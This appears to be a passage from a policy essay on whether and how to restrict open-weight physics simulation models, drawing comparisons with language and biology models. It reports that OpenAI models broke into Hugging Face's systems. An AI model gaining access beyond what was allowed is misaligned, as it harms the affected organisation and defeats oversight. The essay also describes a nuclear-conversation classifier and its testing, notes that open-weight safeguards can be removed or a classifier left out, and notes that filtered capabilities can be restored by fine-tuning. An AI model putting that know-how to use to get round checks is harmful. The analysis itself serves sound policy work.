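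The argument is weaker when the American model is well ahead. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight language models were four to seven months behind the best models of any kind. A gap of that length can matter if the aim is to delay a rival or give defenders time. The risk that users will switch also has more to do with American influence than with how dangerous a model is. If a physics model provided serious uplift that no foreign model could match, the prospect of losing users to Chinese models would be a poor reason to publish it.

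Officials would therefore need to compare a model with its best available substitute. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of safeguard failures similarly starts with how far a failure takes the user beyond existing tools. No comparable scale exists for physics models, and an official who wanted to block one would struggle to show what users would lose.

### American and Chinese policy since July 2026

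The argument over open weights intensified in July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a language model that came close to the best American ones in independent rankings. The company planned to release the weights on 27 July. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be considered.

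Uren opposed a general American ban on foreign open models, partly because American companies had good uses for them. After OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face could not analyse the attack with leading commercial models because their safeguards blocked the malicious commands in its records. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Engineering companies with confidential designs have a similar reason to want models they can run themselves.

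In August the White House finished a voluntary framework under which developers can show powerful models to the government before release. The White House did not plan to publish the text, and the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Brew suggested that the administration might want more American open models after the excitement about Chinese ones.

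Lawfare reported that by September more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, had signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but argued that this was no reason to exempt open models from risk review. That seems right, because reviewing a model before release is much less restrictive than banning it. Review is also more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since a developer can still fix or withdraw a hosted model later.

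Entry 4E091 had always exempted open models, so its repeal in November did not change their position, but it removed the only list entry that might have served as a starting point for a control on weights. If BIS wants a new one, Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest it could publish technical criteria under the same family of temporary entries as 0D521, so that all developers would know the limits. That would be fairer than private letters to individual companies. For physics models, the criteria would need to describe a capability, since a training-compute threshold would miss nearly all of them and a rule for every open-weight model would cover many harmless scientific tools.

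China may also become more restrictive. Uren cites reports from July that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including new open-weight models. The Chinese government has so far promoted AI as a global public good, and Chinese companies have used open releases to win acceptance abroad. But people can quickly remove the safeguards from an open language model, and Uren doubts that Beijing will stay comfortable with letting anyone download increasingly capable ones. If China did impose limits, the argument that American controls drive users to Chinese models would be much weaker. It would still have some force for physics, because a university research group almost anywhere can afford to train a model like those described earlier.

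## What could be done before release instead of licensing weights afterwards?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still change the model, limit who gets it or decide not to release it. Developers and governments have used or proposed four main measures at this stage: reviewing the risks, leaving some data out of training, giving the model only to approved users, and having government experts test it. Nearly all the experience with these measures comes from language and biology models, and physics models differ from both in ways that make several of the measures less useful.

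### The benefits at stake

Researchers who build emulators mostly hope to reduce the computing needed for civilian simulations. The impact statement of *Vectorized Conditional Neural Fields* (2024) mentions weather forecasting and cyclone prediction, where faster results could help people prepare for disasters. *Geometry-Aware Anisotropic Boundary Correction for Aerodynamic Simulation* (2026) presents an emulator, GeoABC, that could lead to lower-drag vehicles and more efficient wings. *GLOBE* (2025) describes another aerodynamic emulator, which could speed up the design of aircraft, cars and energy systems once engineers have validated its predictions. Engine makers would have a similar interest in emulators, as Rolls-Royce did in DYNA3D.

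The American government also wants these models. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research. It will train scientific foundation models on federal datasets, according to McKenzie of the American Institute of Physics.

These benefits, like the risks, are mostly still to come, because current models are not accurate enough for much practical engineering. Delaying or restricting releases would have a more immediate drawback, because researchers improve the models by building on one another's weights, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Walrus.

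### Review by researchers and conferences

The easiest measure is for developers to consider misuse before they publish. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors fill in a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

Several papers on physics models answer that the question does not apply to them. *Tadpole* (2026), which presents a foundation model for three-dimensional PDEs, says only that it poses no such risks. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) cites its training on public simulations, and *Energy-Guided Transport for Projection-Free Physics-Informed Flow Matching* (2026) cites its use of synthetic data on standard equations. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which covers models for nuclear fission and fusion, calls its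 release benign because the reactor concepts are for energy production only.

Other developers acknowledge a risk of military use. The GLOBE paper describes aerodynamic emulators as "inherently dual-use", and *CALM-PDE* (2025) notes in its impact statement that fluid simulations are used in designing military equipment.

Public training data and a developer's peaceful intentions are weak reasons for seeing no risk, because they reveal little about what somebody may later fine-tune a model to do. Outsiders showed this for training data with the DNA model Evo. The GeoABC paper argues more convincingly that its improvements are general and provide no capability specific to a sensitive use. That fits the evidence that general physics models mainly help people who already have codes and data.

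Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, offer a broader version of this test. They would treat an AI system as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it could cause serious harm immediately or after a trivial modification. A system that needs substantial retraining would not count, such as a crop-monitoring model that somebody would have to retrain to recognise military targets. They prefer this test to a limit on training compute because small, specialised systems can have large military effects. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models.

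By this standard, today's general physics models would need no special measures. The hard part is deciding what counts as trivial. Fine-tuning a physics model can take very little computing, but the data and expertise needed to do it for a military system would probably be much harder to get.

Universities, funders and conferences could carry out this kind of review with little harm to open science. Their main handicap is a lack of relevant knowledge, because conference reviewers are experts in machine learning and people who know what would help a weapons programme often cannot discuss it. Biologists have an easier task because export rules name particular dangerous pathogens and toxins, while reviewers of a fluid-flow model have no such list.

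The Energy Department is better placed, since it has decided for decades which of its own codes to release. It is responsible for the Genesis Mission's computing platform, which will combine scientific foundation models with secure access to datasets, according to Mayer Brown (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the mission as an opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research. Such oversight would cover models built on the platform, but not those a university trains on its own machines.

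### Leaving data out of training

Some developers have tried to make open biology models less dangerous by limiting their training data. Evo 2, a successor to Evo, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral data. Filtering made the models moderately worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect was stronger in larger models.

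However, when the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing data, the models recovered almost all the lost performance at modest cost. The researchers concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the relevant data. They withheld their own weights and fine-tuning code.

The study covers one type of model, with a single training run for each version. It measured general ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The cost estimate leaves out finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant protein data are public.

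Developers of language models use similar methods. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's relative weakness at hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Anthropic keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot download the model and add the missing training.

Developers of physics models would struggle to decide what to leave out of the training data. Biology developers can filter out viral proteins because databases label them, but the same equations of fluid flow describe rivers, car bodies and military aircraft. Excluding all fluid simulations would eliminate most of the civilian value of a model like the General Physics Transformer. Excluding only military data would do almost no harm to open science, but it would also change the models little, because published general models already learn mostly from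 public or civilian simulations.

Restoring data that a developer left out of training may be harder in physics than in biology, though, because an outsider could not simply download sensitive test results. Maiwald and colleagues also found that their models needed data from a viral family to do well on it and did not readily generalise from other families. Physics models likewise do much worse on systems absent from their training data. Protecting the data therefore suits physics better than filtering the training set. The agencies and companies that own the test results would do most of the protecting, largely under existing rules.

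### Access for approved users

A developer can also release a model only to people it has checked, or keep the weights and let users send inputs over the internet. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such limits are rare. One study cited there found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source.

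Researchers have proposed limiting access to approved users more widely. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, discusses identifying the riskiest biological design tools and giving only researchers with relevant expertise unrestricted access to them. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when language models should refuse biology questions, recommends opening some sensitive material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It adds that neighbouring fields already verify users by their institution, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified users and purposes while protecting beneficial openness.

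For a physics model, the university or a central distributor would have to check applicants, as the Oak Ridge centre does for MCNP. That would take staff time for as long as people wanted the model, and it would bring the legal duties that open publication avoids.

Science would also lose some outside scrutiny. NTIA lists benefits of open weights including independent audits, research by people who cannot afford to train a model, and the ability to process confidential data without sending them to another company. Approved users would keep most of these benefits, but a researcher without a recognised institution might get none. Offering the model only over the internet would be worse for engineering firms, because they would have to send their designs to the host.

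Approved access would also protect less in physics, because a refused applicant has alternatives. Only a few companies can train a leading language model, so a refusal from one of them matters. General physics models are cheap to train by comparison, and several are already public. Approved access would make more sense for a model trained on data nobody else had.

Hosting is also a weaker safeguard for physics models because their inputs reveal little about the user's purpose. The operator of a language model can often tell from a question that something is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on outside controls. The same is true of physics models, and their inputs are even less revealing. A genetic sequence may match a known pathogen, but a grid of pressures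 and velocities does not show what the user is designing.

Developers can instead forbid some uses in the licence. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025), a paper on making neural networks for physics more accurate, comes with code whose licence prohibits military applications. Such a term hardly restricts civilian science, and law-abiding companies would probably respect it. But to enforce it, the developer would have to discover a breach and sue, which is hardly possible against a secret foreign programme.

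### Testing by government experts

Governments have the classified knowledge that conference reviewers lack, and the US government has already used it to help an AI company. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had developed a classifier with the NNSA and the department's laboratories to sort conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones.

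After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in a form it could share outside classified settings. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags concerning conversations. Because the NNSA could not reveal secrets and Anthropic could not hand over users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

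These figures imply that most of the test prompts were concerning:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80, so the lack of false alarms is encouraging but not conclusive. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East, and a later step that reviewed several conversations together corrected this. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

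Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Some cooperation with other agencies continued, and in June an official said that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

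A classifier that screens conversations would not work for a physics model, because there is no conversation to read. Anyone running open weights on their own computer could also leave the classifier out.

NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, test their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards for these tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST, a government task force formed in 2024 to coordinate such work covers nuclear security and conventional military capabilities, among other subjects.

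These experts could in principle examine a physics model, and Google DeepMind, whose researchers built Kastor, is one of the partners. But the agreements concern leading general-purpose AI. The centre also tests some open models after release, which can inform policy but cannot stop the release. In a July assessment, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

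The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August is narrower. It stems from an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The programme would therefore not cover a network that predicts heat flow, which has no such ability. The order also explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

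The Federation of American Scientists criticises the programme for having the NSA both set the standard and judge each model against it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it also objects that the order does not publicly define the models it covers or set criteria for trusted partners. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. Secrecy would be a particular problem for university physicists, who would have to abandon or change a model without being able to check the reason if officials found a danger but could not explain it.

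A 30-day wait would be a minor burden for most universities, but government experts would have to spend time on many harmless models. For nuclear risks, that time might be better spent elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which draws on workshops with nuclear security experts, suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing AI, because nuclear material is harder to obtain than knowledge. That reasoning is weaker for conventional arms.

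### Export rules that slow testing

Safety tests can require an export licence. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that many of the best testers of AI models' biological abilities are Canadian, British or European. If a model produces controlled information during a test, showing the results to a foreign colleague can be a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in a few weeks. They may therefore delay the release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

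The Commerce Department's rules allow certain biological technology to be shared without a licence with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military information are much stricter, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled biological agents. Americans are also subject to rules against supporting weapons programmes. Bloomfield and colleagues think these rules should not apply to honest safety testing, but they say that researchers may hold back without explicit guidance from BIS.

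In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without separate licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exception for approved organisations, which could require staff screening, record-keeping, audits and limits on testers' nationalities. They also see some value in the existing law, because a company that could be liable for what its model tells foreign users has a reason to test it carefully.

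Physicists who checked a general model only against public simulations would not need an export licence to share the results with foreign colleagues. They might need one if they compared the model with controlled measurements from an aircraft or engine maker. Research groups in this field often include foreign scientists, so a university might need a licence to show a German colleague the results of a safety review, even though it could publish the reviewed model without one. The proposed exception would not necessarily help, because it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing but not conventional weapons.
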